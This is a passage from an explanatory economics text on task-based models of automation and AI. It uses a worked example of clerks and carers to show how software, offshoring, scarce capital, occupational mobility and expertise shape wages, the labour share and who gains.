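New tasks help clerks where better tools do not because the same clerks spread their work over more tasks. Instead of doing more of the same 40 tasks at falling prices, they move some of their hours to tasks that have had little work put into them so far.

The term with M affects everyone else, because each old task becomes a smaller part of production as the number of tasks grows. In the table, clerks can do the new tasks for 0.8 a unit at their old wage, so firms adopt them. The clerks' relative wage rises by half and total pay rises by about 1 percent, but carers, who now do 40 tasks out of 110 instead of 40 out of 100, lose almost a fifth of their pay. Carers would gain only if the clerks could do the new tasks for less than about 0.22 a unit.

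This fits poorly with *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, which defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable and identifies new tasks as the one category that creates only winners. In the simple model, new tasks benefit workers as a group and those who get the new tasks, but not every occupation. The economist Joshua Gans wrote in *wtf is pro worker ai* that he did not know what pro-worker AI was and, having read the paper, doubted that anyone did. The term is at least less clear-cut than the paper's list of categories suggests.

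Not all new tasks pay well. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehouses and delivery, and Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson attribute their low pay to how quickly most people can learn the work. The no-overlap assumption rules out new tasks that most people can learn, because it means only clerks can do a new clerical task. It also rules out tools that let less trained workers take on the tasks of more expert ones, as a blood oximeter does in medicine.

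In the table, offshoring has the same effects as automation, including the return of some payroll work to local clerks once they earn 0.8. This holds only if the foreign office, like software, can take on any amount of work at the same price. If foreign wages rose as orders came in, more of the work would stay at home. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that losing tasks to offshoring lowered American workers' pay in a similar way to losing tasks to machines, though offshoring accounts for a smaller part of the changes in pay since 1980.

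### When one product does several of these things

Few real products belong in just one row of the table. Screenwriters welcomed word processors, which automated typing and retyping, but went on strike in 2023, partly over generative AI. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson explain the difference by which tasks are at stake. Automating retyping gives writers more time for drafting stories, the work studios pay them for, whereas generative AI could take over the drafting itself.

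Software companies often present a product that takes over some tasks and speeds up the rest as help for its users. Acemoglu and colleagues warn against calling everything that works alongside people "augmenting technology", and the clerks' economy illustrates why. Suppose a package does ten clerical tasks at 0.6 a unit, cheap enough to keep all ten, and leaves the other thirty unchanged. With λ = 0.5, clerks earn 0.56 of a carer's wage, and their own wage is 0.75. A new feature, meant to help clerks, then makes them 25 percent faster at the thirty tasks they still do. The economy produces more and carers gain again, but the clerks' relative wage drops to 0.45 and their own wage falls another 7 percent, to 0.70.

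## How output and average pay rise, and who receives the gain

Growth in output does not change clerks' pay relative to carers', but it affects what each of them can buy. With λ = 1, software that cost 0.8 left clerks 12.4 percent poorer and carers 16.8 percent richer. Both figures depend on how much the software saved and how many tasks the clerks lost.

### The size of the productivity gain

Acemoglu and colleagues write the rise in TFP from automation as a sum over groups of workers:

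TFP gain = sum over groups of (income share × task loss × cost saving)

A group's income share is its pay as a fraction of gross output. For the clerks, who earned 40 percent of output and lost a quarter of their tasks to software that saved 20 percent, the gain is:

0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.02

The ten tasks used to take 25 clerks, at a cost of 25 goods. Software does the same work for 20 goods, and the 5 goods saved are 2 percent of the old output of 250. If lifting robots also took over 5 percent of the carers' tasks at a saving of 30 percent, that would add another 0.6 percent (0.4 × 0.05 × 0.3).

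The formula's gain of five goods is 2.5 percent of the 200 that workers earned, but average pay in the worked example rose by only 2.2 percent. The formula is accurate when the automated tasks are a tiny part of the economy, and in the example they are ten out of a hundred. Automating the first task saves 20 percent because clerks earn 1. After nine tasks have been automated, clerks earn 0.89, so automating the tenth saves only about 10 percent.

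A smaller correction goes the other way. Firms buy more of a task when it becomes cheaper, so they save a little more than the fall in its price suggests. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in their definition:

cost saving = [1 − (machine cost / labour cost)^(1−λ)] / (1 − λ)

If software costs 0.8 where a clerk costs 1, this gives 20 percent when λ is close to 0, 21.1 percent when λ is 0.5, and 22.3 percent as λ approaches 1.

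### So-so automation

The formula multiplies the task loss by the cost saving, so a large task loss can bring only a small productivity gain. Software that took over a quarter of the clerks' tasks and saved 2 percent on each would add 0.2 percent to TFP. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technology "so-so". Savings are small where people were already good at the task, or where the machine is only just good enough to replace them. A telephone menu, for example, may cost a firm nearly as much as a clerk who answers the calls. Restrepo thinks such automation could explain the changes in American pay, if it raised productivity only slightly and left few other tasks for workers without degrees to move to.

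The next table varies the cost of the software in the clerks' economy, with λ = 1 throughout.

| Cost of the software | Tasks it takes over | Clerk's wage | Carer's wage | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 3.9 | 0.950 | 1.053 | 1.001 |
| 0.866 | 10 | 0.866 | 1.155 | 1.010 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.876 | 1.168 | 1.022 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.937 | 1.249 | 1.093 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.967 | 1.289 | 1.128 |
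| 0.316 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.333 | 1.167 |

The average wage rises in every row, but the clerk's wage falls at first and then recovers. While the software costs between 0.866 and 1, clerks and software share the ten tasks. No firm will pay a clerk more than the software would cost, so the clerk's wage falls with the price of the software. At 0.866, firms have just automated all ten tasks, and the clerk's wage is at its lowest, 13.4 percent less than before. At these new wages, firms save nothing by using software instead of clerks.

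Any further fall in the price of the software raises clerks' wages, because they have no more tasks to lose to it. Cheaper software lowers the cost of production and raises output, which raises the pay of everyone still working. But clerks' wages recover slowly because the savings are spread across both groups. They return to 1 only when the software costs about 0.316, less than a third of the clerks' original wage.

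So clerks lose most from software that is barely good enough to replace them in every task it can do. Even worse software, at 0.99, would hardly affect them, because firms would give it very little work. At 0.95, clerks lose 5 goods in total, while the whole economy gains about a quarter of a good.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that if only one group loses tasks and the cost saving is small enough, that group's real wage must fall. Restrepo adds that large enough savings raise everyone's wage. How large they must be depends heavily on λ. When λ is 0.5, clerks are worse off however cheap the software gets. If it were free, they would earn about 0.92 and carers 1.64, because free payroll work makes care relatively scarcer. This result depends on clerks earning half of all wages. A larger group would keep more of the savings from automating its tasks.

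### Why the average wage must rise

In the table, clerks can lose but workers as a whole cannot, because wages are set by the condition that the final good costs exactly 1 to make.

If software priced at 0.8 arrives and wages have not yet changed, a unit of the final good costs 0.978 to make, so firms expand. They can get any number of machines at the old price but no more workers, so they bid up wages until a unit costs 1 again. Clerks' wages may fall because firms need fewer clerks per task, but carers' wages must then rise by more than enough to offset the fall.

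In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the TFP gain from a small change exactly equals the sum of all groups' percentage wage changes, each weighted by the group's share of gross output. Restrepo traces the idea to Herbert Simon in 1965.

Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot arithmetic*, reach a similar result in a different way. They find that new technology raises average wages if investment goods, such as machines and software, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, a condition the data support. They also think a new technology is unlikely to lower every worker's wage.

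The argument depends on elastically supplied capital, competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both workers and machines doubles output. If production also needed something in fixed supply, such as land in a city centre, firms would bid for that too, and its owners would receive part of the gain.

Competition stops firms from keeping the savings. The 2017 working-paper version of *Robot arithmetic* explicitly requires that the new technology not weaken competition. Suppose the software, at 0.8, also let firms charge 2.3 percent more than their costs, roughly what it saves them at the old wages. Clerks would earn 0.848 and carers 1.131, so the average wage would fall by 1 percent, and profits would rise from zero to 6.4 goods.

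### When machines are scarce

The assumption that firms can get more machines at the same price is the least plausible of the three in the short run. At a software cost of 0.4, firms in the clerks' economy use 97 units of capital instead of 50, and the extra machines take time to build.

Suppose instead that the economy has only its original 50 units of capital. They can move freely between the old machine tasks and the new software, and their owners rent them to whoever pays most. A unit of clerical work still takes 0.4 units of capital.

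| | Before | Software at 0.4, capital elastic | Software at 0.4, capital fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 250 | 322.4 | 264.5 |
| Capital in use | 50 | 96.7 | 50 |
| Price of a unit of capital | 1 | 1 | 1.59 |
| Clerk's wage | 1 | 0.967 | 0.793 |
| Carer's wage | 1 | 1.289 | 1.058 |
| Average wage | 1 | 1.128 | 0.926 |

The average wage rises by 12.8 percent if firms can get more capital and falls by 7.4 percent if they can't. The technology is the same in both cases, and output rises in both.

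If the capital stock is fixed, a third of it moves into clerical work, leaving a third less for each of the old machine tasks. Those tasks become scarce, so the rent on capital rises by 59 percent. The cost of the final good still has to return to 1, and the higher rent more than offsets the savings from automation, so average wages have to fall. Owners of capital receive 79.3 units of the final good instead of 50. About half of the extra 29.3 is new output, and the other half comes out of wages.

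Scarce capital also discourages automation. If software needs 0.8 units of capital instead of 0.4, firms with a fixed stock of capital automate only about three of the ten tasks, because the rent on capital rises as soon as they start. Output rises by 0.3 percent and the average wage falls by 3.5 percent.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* compares the same two cases in a model with a private and a public sector. When firms can rent as much capital as they like at the world price, automation raises the wage by 2.8 percent. When the capital stock is fixed, the rental rate rises from 0.158 to about 0.17, the saving on an automated task shrinks from 20 percent to 3 or 4 percent, and the wage falls by 9 to 10 percent. The paper suggests treating the fixed-capital case as the short run and the other as the long run, though it does not model the transition between them.

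According to *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), when capital is fixed, automation can raise or lower wages depending on how much capital there is per worker and how many tasks machines already do. If machines can't do any tasks, capital earns nothing, however much of it there is. Automating the first tasks uses idle or underused capital, and wages rise along with output. But as the same capital spreads over more tasks, each newly automated task adds less to output, and workers crowd into the remaining tasks. Past some threshold, further automation still raises output and the return on capital but lowers wages.

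Wages therefore depend partly on how quickly AI capital can grow. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango 2026) cites an estimate that American spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, and that quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. If so, a given amount of AI work became much cheaper, which looks more like the elastic case than the fixed one. There could still be shortages of other things that AI firms need, or of capital elsewhere as investment moves into AI.

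### Who owns the machines

In the static model with elastic capital, machines earn no more than they cost to make. Workers receive all of net output both before and after automation, so when automation displaces some workers, the only people who gain are other workers.

That changes when capital is scarce, and it can also change in the long run. Building machines requires saving, and if people save more only when the return is higher, firms have to offer a higher return to get the capital that automation needs. In *Uneven Growth* (2022), Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo study a model of this kind, in which automation raises the return on wealth. People who already own wealth gain from the higher return and from reinvesting it, while wages can stagnate.

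In Yango's model of workers and retirees, an improvement in AI raises the return on all capital, and on AI capital most of all. It also raises wages, unless firms can replace workers with AI much more easily than standard estimates suggest.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which doing a task generates the data that machines need to learn it. If tasks are poor substitutes, firms put more effort into those that machines still do badly, which generates the data needed to automate them next. Wages rise at first, but in the long run the productivity and displacement effects cancel out and wages stop growing. When the model includes saving and investment, output growth becomes explosive, but long-run wages still stagnate.

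Both of these models have a single kind of worker, so they describe how income is split between labour and capital. In the clerks' economy with a fixed stock, an occupation can lose both because machines take over its tasks and because those machines become expensive. Clerks face both problems and are 20.7 percent poorer at a software cost of 0.4. Carers, who face only the higher machine prices, are still 5.8 percent better off.

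### Why the labour share falls

In the one-product model with elastic capital, automation always lowers the labour share, whatever the value of λ and however much the machines save.

The old machine tasks still cost 1 each, the same as the final good, so they still take 20 percent of spending. Whatever firms spend on the newly automated tasks therefore comes out of the labour share. In the worked example, where λ was 1, the labour share fell from 80 to 70 percent. With λ = 0.5, firms spend less on a task when it becomes cheaper, so software that costs 0.6 per task and takes over ten tasks lowers the labour share only to about 72 percent.

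Workers still receive all of net output here. Their share of gross output falls because the economy uses up more goods in production, not because anyone else is getting richer. With a fixed capital stock, however, workers' share of net output drops to 86 percent and the rest goes to owners.

The rule is less reliable in an economy with many products. Restrepo shows that automation lowers the labour share of the firms and industries that adopt it, compared with those that don't. The direction of the effect on the whole economy is harder to determine, because automation also raises wages in general and moves spending between firms and industries that use different amounts of labour. For example, if customers moved to labour-intensive services as manufactured goods got cheaper, the economy's labour share could fall by less than the drop in the factories' share would suggest.

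### The record low in the United States

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the labour share in the American nonfarm business sector was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The first quarter's share, 53.7 percent, had also been a record low.

The model predicts a falling labour share, but other things can also cause one. The share is the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit, so it falls when prices rise faster than labour costs, even if no firm buys a machine. Most of the second-quarter fall happened this way. In the slightly broader business sector, which includes farms, labour costs per unit rose by 0.3 percent over the quarter and prices by 1.8 percent. That gap lowers the labour share from 53.7 to about 52.9 percent. Profits per unit at nonfinancial corporations grew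 at an annual rate of 43 percent.

Productivity grew at an annual rate of only 1.4 percent in that quarter. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.1 percent a year, the same as the average since 1947. Automation could still be responsible, because so-so automation would lower the labour share without raising productivity much. But the productivity figures give no evidence of it, and the labour share fell by almost a full percentage point in three months, which is very fast for a change in who does which tasks.

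The longer decline in the labour share has several possible causes. A report on GDN Online in August 2026 named weaker unions, the move of well-paid manufacturing jobs to cheaper countries, automation and possibly AI. In the task-based model, offshoring lowers the labour share just as automation does, so a fall in the share doesn't by itself show which one caused it.

The labour share is also hard to measure. The Bureau can't observe how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work, so it assumes that the self-employed earn as much an hour as employees in the same sector. It also measures output before subtracting worn-out capital. If firms replace long-lasting buildings with software that needs renewing every few years, they spend more of their output on replacing capital, and the labour share can fall with no gain to the owners. To find out how much automation contributes to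 the fall, economists have to compare industries or groups of workers that lost many tasks with others that lost few.

### Whether the winners could compensate the losers

When software costs 0.8, carers gain 16.8 goods in total and clerks lose 12.4. If each carer gave 0.124 goods to a different clerk, every clerk would be back at 1 and every carer would still have 1.044. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Automation passes this test whenever it raises net output.

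The test shows only whether compensation is possible. Carers have no reason to pay it, and firms have none either, because they have only bought the cheapest input. For clerks to get anything back, a government has to tax other people and pay them.

In the simplest model, everyone works the same hours whatever they earn, so taxing the carers to compensate the clerks wastes nothing. If people work less when the government taxes them more, as they may in Restrepo's version, some of the surplus disappears. The economy can bear a larger loss when the machines are better. At a software cost of 0.5, the government could lose three quarters of what it took from the carers' gains and still fully compensate the clerks. At 0.8 it could lose about a quarter. At 0.95, where the carers gain 5.3 goods and the clerks lose 5, it could lose only 5 percent. Compensating the losers from so-so automation is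 therefore hard, because it produces little surplus to compensate them with.

Who should be taxed to compensate the clerks depends on how scarce capital is. When the supply of capital is elastic, all the gains go to the carers as higher wages. With a fixed capital stock and software at 0.4, the clerks lose 20.7 goods, the carers gain only 5.8 and the owners of capital gain 29.3, so most of the compensation would have to come from the owners.

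## When displaced workers can change occupation

In the examples so far, clerks could not leave clerical work. With λ = 1 and software at 0.8, a clerk earned 0.876 and a carer 1.168, a gap large enough that many clerks would look for care work. If enough of them move, the gap narrows, and if they can move freely, it disappears.

### If clerks can become carers at no cost

Suppose that any clerk can become a carer overnight and do as much care work as an experienced one. Software still does ten of the forty clerical tasks at 0.8 a unit, and λ is 1. Clerks keep leaving as long as carers earn more, so the two wages must end up equal. Writing w for both:

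w^0.7 × 0.8^0.1 = 1

w = 0.8^(−1/7) = 1.032

Firms spend 30 percent of output on clerical tasks and 40 percent on care. When wages are equal, the 200 workers divide in the same proportion, into about 86 clerks and 114 carers. So about 14 clerks become carers, everyone earns 3.2 percent more than before the software arrived, and the relative wage of clerks is still 1.

The wage equation still holds. The clerks' task share has fallen by a quarter, but fewer clerks now divide it, while more carers divide theirs. The software has displaced clerks just as much as when they couldn't move, but the effect appears in headcount instead of pay. A researcher who looked only at wages would see no effect specific to clerks. This result doesn't depend on λ either. With λ = 0.5, the same 14 clerks move and everyone earns 1.030.

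A firm can reduce its number of clerks without dismissing anyone. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that displaced workers can change roles within a firm, or the firm can hire fewer new people. American firms seem to have adjusted to generative AI in the second way, since Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) attribute a shortfall in young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations mainly to reduced hiring.

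Clerks gain from free movement, but carers lose. Carers earn 1.032 when clerks can enter their occupation and 1.168 when they can't, so carers have a reason to support licences or long training requirements. Net output is 206.5 when clerks can move and 204.4 when they can't, because the movers leave work where an extra person adds 0.876 for work where an extra person at first adds 1.168.

Free movement also leads firms to automate more. When clerks could not change occupation, firms used software that cost 0.95 for only about four of the ten tasks, because clerks' wages fell until they could compete with it. Clerks who can change occupation don't accept 0.95, so firms automate all ten tasks, and wages in both occupations rise to 1.007.

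Wages can still fall after automation even if workers can change occupation. In the economy with a fixed stock of capital and software at 0.4, clerks earned 0.793 and carers 1.058. If clerks could move freely, both groups would earn 0.932, less than before automation. Moving spreads the loss from scarce capital across all workers without removing it.

### When moving is costly

Most people lose something when they change occupation. A 50-year-old clerk who becomes a carer gives up skills that took decades to learn and will be slower than colleagues for a while. The example can include this loss by assuming that a former clerk does only a fraction of the care work that other carers do and is paid in proportion.

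| Care work done by a former clerk (carer = 1) | Clerks who move | Clerk's wage | Carer's wage | Clerk's relative wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or less | 0 | 0.876 | 1.168 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.909 | 1.136 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.972 | 1.080 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 1.032 | 1.032 | 1 |

Clerks' pay cannot fall below what they could earn in another occupation. If former clerks do 90 percent as much care work as carers, clerks start to leave once their pay drops below 90 percent of a carer's, which stops it from falling further. If they do only 70 percent as much, none leave, because clerks still earn 75 percent of a carer's pay after automation. Relative pay therefore falls by whichever is smaller, the drop that losing tasks would cause if clerks could not leave, or the drop that would make leaving worthwhile, which is larger when switching occupations is harder.

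People also differ in how easily they can change occupation. Suppose 5 of the 100 clerks could do care work as well as any carer and the other 95 couldn't do it at all. The five leave, which raises the wage of the 95 who stay from 0.876 to 0.927, or 83 percent of a carer's wage. The five moves close about a third of the wage gap, and much of the benefit goes to the clerks who stay.

### Competing at the edge of other people's work

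Clerks can compete with carers without becoming carers. Care work includes some paperwork, such as writing up visits, ordering supplies and drawing up the rota. When clerks become cheaper, a care home has a reason to give them these tasks, which leaves fewer for carers. *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes* (Koca, 2025) describes how a worker exposed to AI can limit the damage by switching to the next-best occupation, which also creates new competition for people already working there. Measures of AI exposure typically leave out this competition, so an occupation with a low score can still lose pay.

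Ripple effects spread through tasks that could easily go to either group, usually called "marginal tasks". The strength of these effects depends on how quickly one group's advantage over the other fades from task to task. Acemoglu and colleagues show this with low-skill and high-skill workers, in an example that goes back to 2001 work by Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti. The two groups in the example could also be clerks and carers.

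Tasks lie along a line from 0, pure paperwork, to 1, pure care. For the task at point x, one clerk makes (1−x)^(1/κ) units and one carer makes x^(1/κ). Neither group is better overall, and there are no machines yet. Firms give each task to whoever does it more cheaply, so when wages are equal, clerks do the tasks below 0.5 and carers do those above it.

The higher κ is, the more alike clerks and carers are. At the task at 0.25, a clerk does three times as much as a carer when κ is 1, but only about a third more when κ is 4. If clerks' pay then falls to 95 percent of carers' pay, the border between the two groups moves from 0.5 to 0.513 when κ is 1, and to 0.551 when κ is 4. Clerks therefore gain about four times as many tasks from the same pay cut when κ is 4.

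This gives the elasticity of substitution between clerks and carers, the same quantity as σ in the older model of skilled and unskilled workers:

elasticity between groups = 1 + κ

In this example, the elasticity of substitution between clerks and carers is 1 + κ. The 1 is the value of λ, and κ comes from tasks moving between the two groups. More generally, the second term is the percentage by which a group's task share grows when the other group's wage rises by 1 percent, divided by the other group's share of income. Clerks and carers are perfect substitutes within any single task, but the economy-wide elasticity is only 2 when κ is 1, because each group specialises in the tasks it does relatively well.

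Estimates of this elasticity depend on whether firms could reassign tasks in the period or place studied. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if firms couldn't, the estimate will be λ and will miss the second part. The well-known estimate of about 1.4 for skilled and unskilled workers includes both parts. If λ is 0.5, the other 0.9 must come from the two groups taking over each other's tasks.

### The propagation matrix

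To illustrate ripples, let κ be 1, so that clerks and carers each begin with 50 of every 100 tasks and earn equal pay. Software takes over 2 of the clerks' tasks, well away from the border, and cuts the cost of each by 20 percent. The clerks' task loss is 4 percent. If the border could not move, clerks would have 48 tasks and carers 50, and clerks' relative pay would fall by 4 percent.

But clerks are now the cheaper group, so firms move some of the carers' marginal tasks to them. This shift stops when clerks have about 48.5 tasks and carers 49.5. Clerks have then regained a quarter of the tasks they lost, all from carers, and their relative wage is 0.98 instead of 0.96.

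The propagation matrix is a table of these results for every pair of groups. For clerks and carers it has four entries. Each gives the percentage fall in one group's wage, with output held constant, when software takes over 1 percent of that group's tasks or the other group's.

| | Clerks lose 1% of their tasks | Carers lose 1% of their tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in clerks' wage | 0.75 | 0.25 |
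| Fall in carers' wage | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The diagonal entries, both 0.75 here, measure how much of its own loss a group bears, and the off-diagonal entries measure how much the other group bears. A 4 percent task loss for clerks therefore lowers their wage by 3 percent and carers' wage by 1 percent, which matches the count of tasks. In the no-ripples economy, the diagonal entries would be 1/λ and the others zero.

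Each entry in the matrix adds up the effects of every round of adjustment. When clerks take tasks from carers, carers' pay falls. This makes carers more competitive, so they regain some of the tasks, which changes pay again. With many occupations, the effects also spread from carers to the occupations that compete with them.

Adding output growth of about 2.4 percent leaves clerks 0.6 percent poorer and carers 1.4 percent richer. Without ripples, clerks would have lost 1.6 percent and carers gained 2.4 percent. The average wage rises by 0.4 percent in both cases. At the border, a clerk and a carer cost the firm the same, so replacing one with the other saves nothing, and ripples change only who gets the gain. This holds exactly for small changes. When automation is large enough to open a wide gap in pay, reassignment also adds to the gain, as it did when 14 clerks became carers.

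Ripple effects cannot lower carers' pay by more than clerks' pay. Carers lose tasks only because clerks have become cheaper relative to them, so if carers' wages fell further than clerks' wages, carers would become the cheaper group and take the tasks back. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this for any number of groups by showing that the largest entry in each column of the matrix is always on the diagonal. By similar reasoning, when several groups lose tasks to machines at once, an occupation that lost none cannot lose more pay than its worst-hit neighbour, because it would then be the cheapest of them and would win tasks back.

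When an occupation loses tasks, its own pay also falls less if it is small, because it can spread more of the loss over a larger occupation. Suppose clerks earned three quarters of all income and carers one quarter, with κ still 1. If clerks lost 4 percent of their tasks, their pay would fall by 3.5 percent and carers' pay by 1.5 percent. If carers lost 4 percent of their tasks, their pay would fall by 2.5 percent and clerks' pay by 0.5 percent. The gap that opens is 2 percent in both cases.

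Workers can also compete with machines for marginal tasks. In the economy with λ = 0.5, clerks competed with software instead of carers when they took back payroll tasks. Such a group gains less than others when output grows, because growth raises wages but not the price of machines, so firms give some of the group's tasks to machines as its pay rises. In the matrix, the group's row sums to less than 1/λ.

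### When the nearby occupations lose tasks too

Ripples protect a group less when its neighbours also lose tasks. If clerks lose 4 percent of their tasks and carers lose 3 percent in the original example, the matrix gives a wage fall of 3.75 percent for clerks and 3.25 percent for carers, before output growth. Clerks shed only a quarter of a percentage point of their loss, compared with a full point when carers lost nothing. If both groups lose 4 percent, neither sheds any of its loss.

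*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan 2025) maps 306 US occupations by their cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills, and assumes that workers substitute for each other less the farther apart their occupations are. Automation and AI both tend to reduce demand for occupations that are close together on this map, so the jobs that displaced workers could most easily take are losing demand as well. Fan estimates that 20 to 50 percent of a fall in demand passes through to wages, and that changing occupation recovers only about 20 percent of workers' wage losses. If these estimates are right, clerks in a real economy are much closer to the top row of the table of moving costs than to the bottom row.

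Automation can also lower pay in occupations that were not automated, because displaced workers compete for jobs there. Acemoglu and colleagues consider two groups with very similar skills. The groups compete for nearly all the same tasks, so their wages move together, and automation that lowers one group's real wages also lowers the other's. They use this result to explain how automating the tasks of middle-skilled workers can reduce wages at the bottom of the pay scale, where displaced workers look for other work.

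At the opposite extreme, every group is as good as every other at nearly every task. The loss then spreads over all workers and all wages change by the same amount. Since the average wage must rise when the supply of capital is elastic, everyone gains. The outcome is the same as in the free-movement economy, but it comes about through shifts in marginal tasks instead of changes of job. A group becomes poorer in real terms only if its task losses are concentrated, it cannot compete closely with workers whose tasks were not automated, and automation reduces costs only slightly.

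### What the static comparison leaves out

The two clerk economies, with relative wages of 0.75 and 1, can also represent one economy at two dates. Suppose three clerks retire each year, and the young people who would have replaced them become carers instead. After two years there are 94 clerks and 106 carers, and clerks earn 85 percent of carers' pay. After just under five years the gap has gone, although no clerk has changed occupation. The one-quarter fall in clerks' relative wage applies to a period when firms have installed all the software they want but workers have barely started to adjust. That period could last five years or thirty, and a static model can't be used to determine its length.

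Expectations could shorten it. If young people see the software coming and ten fewer of them become clerks, there are 90 clerks and 110 carers when it arrives. Clerks' relative pay has by then risen from 1 to 1.22, so the drop of a quarter takes it to 0.92 instead of 0.75. Comparing the two equilibria while holding the number of workers in each occupation fixed would miss the earlier rise, and a researcher who used those years as the baseline would overstate the damage.

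Learning on the job also changes what work people can do. A dissertation by Kashkarov estimates a model of this using two American surveys, the Current Population Survey and the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed the same people since 1979. Some workers in routine jobs respond to automation by learning new skills and moving into nonroutine cognitive work, such as professional and managerial jobs. Most of them learn quickly, and their arrival significantly dampens the rise in pay that nonroutine cognitive workers would otherwise get. They are like the five people in the clerks' economy who can do care work, except that they had to learn their new work first.

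This kind of selection makes wage data harder to interpret. If the most able clerks leave, the occupation's average pay falls even if no individual's pay does. Part of a measured fall in an occupation's relative wage can therefore come from a change in who works there. The example rules this out by assuming that all clerks are identical.

The result that automation always raises productivity assumes that tasks produce only output, and it can fail when workers also learn from them. In Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), successive generations of workers do junior tasks early in their careers and gain the experience they need for harder, better-paid ones. If so-so automation takes over the junior tasks, the saving is small and fewer people gain that experience, so total output can fall. For example, payroll software that is only slightly cheaper than a junior clerk saves an office little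 now and may later leave it without a senior clerk who understands the payroll.

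## When machines take only some of an occupation's tasks

In the clerks' economy, a clerk who lost the payroll to software could spend the spare hours on any other clerical task, and the software did not change who could be a clerk. The tasks in real jobs are harder to separate. A small firm's bookkeeper keeps the ledger, chases unpaid invoices and explains the accounts to the owner, and the firm can't easily hire a different person for each task. When a machine takes over some of the tasks in a job like this, it may also change how much training the rest of the job requires.

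Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that this change in required training can determine whether an occupation's pay rises or falls. If machines take the tasks that need the most training, less qualified people can enter the occupation and pay falls. When machines take the simple tasks instead, the job becomes more demanding, so fewer people qualify and pay rises.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

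Their main example is a pair of American occupations that both lost many routine tasks to computers.

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.538 million |
| Workers in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Real hourly pay in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements by hand. Computers now do much of that, and the clerks still handle the problems and decisions that need specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications. They kept counting, stocking and weighing goods, which most people can learn quickly.

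In 1980 inventory clerks earned 9 percent more than accounting clerks, but by 2018 they earned 32 percent less than accounting clerks. Relative to the average real wage, which rose by about a quarter in the same data, accounting clerks' wages went up by roughly a tenth and inventory clerks' wages fell by roughly 30 percent. Computers had taken routine tasks from both occupations, and that fact alone would have led us to expect both relative wages to fall.

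### Expertise as a barrier to entry

Autor and Thompson rank all tasks from simple to expert. A worker can do every task up to his or her level and none above it. Generic tasks, such as packing light boxes or greeting customers, are at the bottom of the ranking. They need no training, and in the model machines never take them over. An occupation combines generic tasks with expert ones, and everyone who works in it must do all the tasks that machines don't. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter.

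Suppose the scale of expertise runs from 0 to 1, an occupation's hardest task is at 0.6, and machines can do every expert task up to 0.3. Workers in the occupation still need expertise of 0.6, but they produce and earn more because machines do the easier part of the job cheaply. Their pay keeps rising as machines move up the scale, until the machines reach 0.6. At that point, no expert tasks are left in the occupation, and anyone can do the generic tasks that remain. Less qualified workers move in, and pay drops at once to the level of unskilled work. In this model, automation always raises total output but also always makes some workers worse off.

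### A certificate in the clerks' economy

A few changes to the clerks' economy illustrate both cases. Of the 200 workers, 80 have a bookkeeping certificate and work as clerks, and the other 120 are carers without one. Ten of the forty clerical tasks require the certificate. Every clerk must do all the clerical tasks that software doesn't, so carers initially cannot become clerks, although clerks could do care work. Software then becomes able to do ten clerical tasks at 0.5 a unit, either the ten that require the certificate or ten that don't.

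The elasticity of substitution between tasks within an occupation is still 1. Firms can now also substitute between clerical work and care work as a whole, and the table shows results for three values of the elasticity of substitution between the two occupations.

| Elasticity between occupations | Clerk's relative wage before | After software takes ten simple tasks | After software takes the ten expert tasks | Number of clerks after it takes the expert tasks |
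|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 1 | 86 |
| 1.57 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1 | 91 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1 | 116 |

When the software automates the expert tasks, carers can do the remaining thirty. They move into clerical work until both occupations pay the same, which raises the number of clerks above the original 80.

When the software takes simple tasks, nobody new can enter, and the clerks' relative wage can move either way. Clerical work has become cheaper, so firms buy more of it, but clerks now do only thirty of its forty tasks. If the elasticity is 4, the value Autor and Thompson use in their own illustrations, firms buy so much more that the relative wage rises. If it is 1, the relative wage falls by a quarter, just as it did when nobody needed a certificate. For a small number of automated tasks, clerks' relative pay rises only if:

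(elasticity − 1) × ln (cost of a clerk / cost of the software) > 1

With an elasticity of 4, the software raises pay only if it costs less than 72 percent of what a clerk costs. With an elasticity of 1.57, it has to cost less than about 17 percent. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) uses 1.57 for American occupations, the midpoint of two published estimates. Autor and Thompson assume an elasticity above 1 and machines productive enough to raise pay. Their result depends on bookkeeping software having been that cheap, which it may have been.

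### How firm the assumptions are

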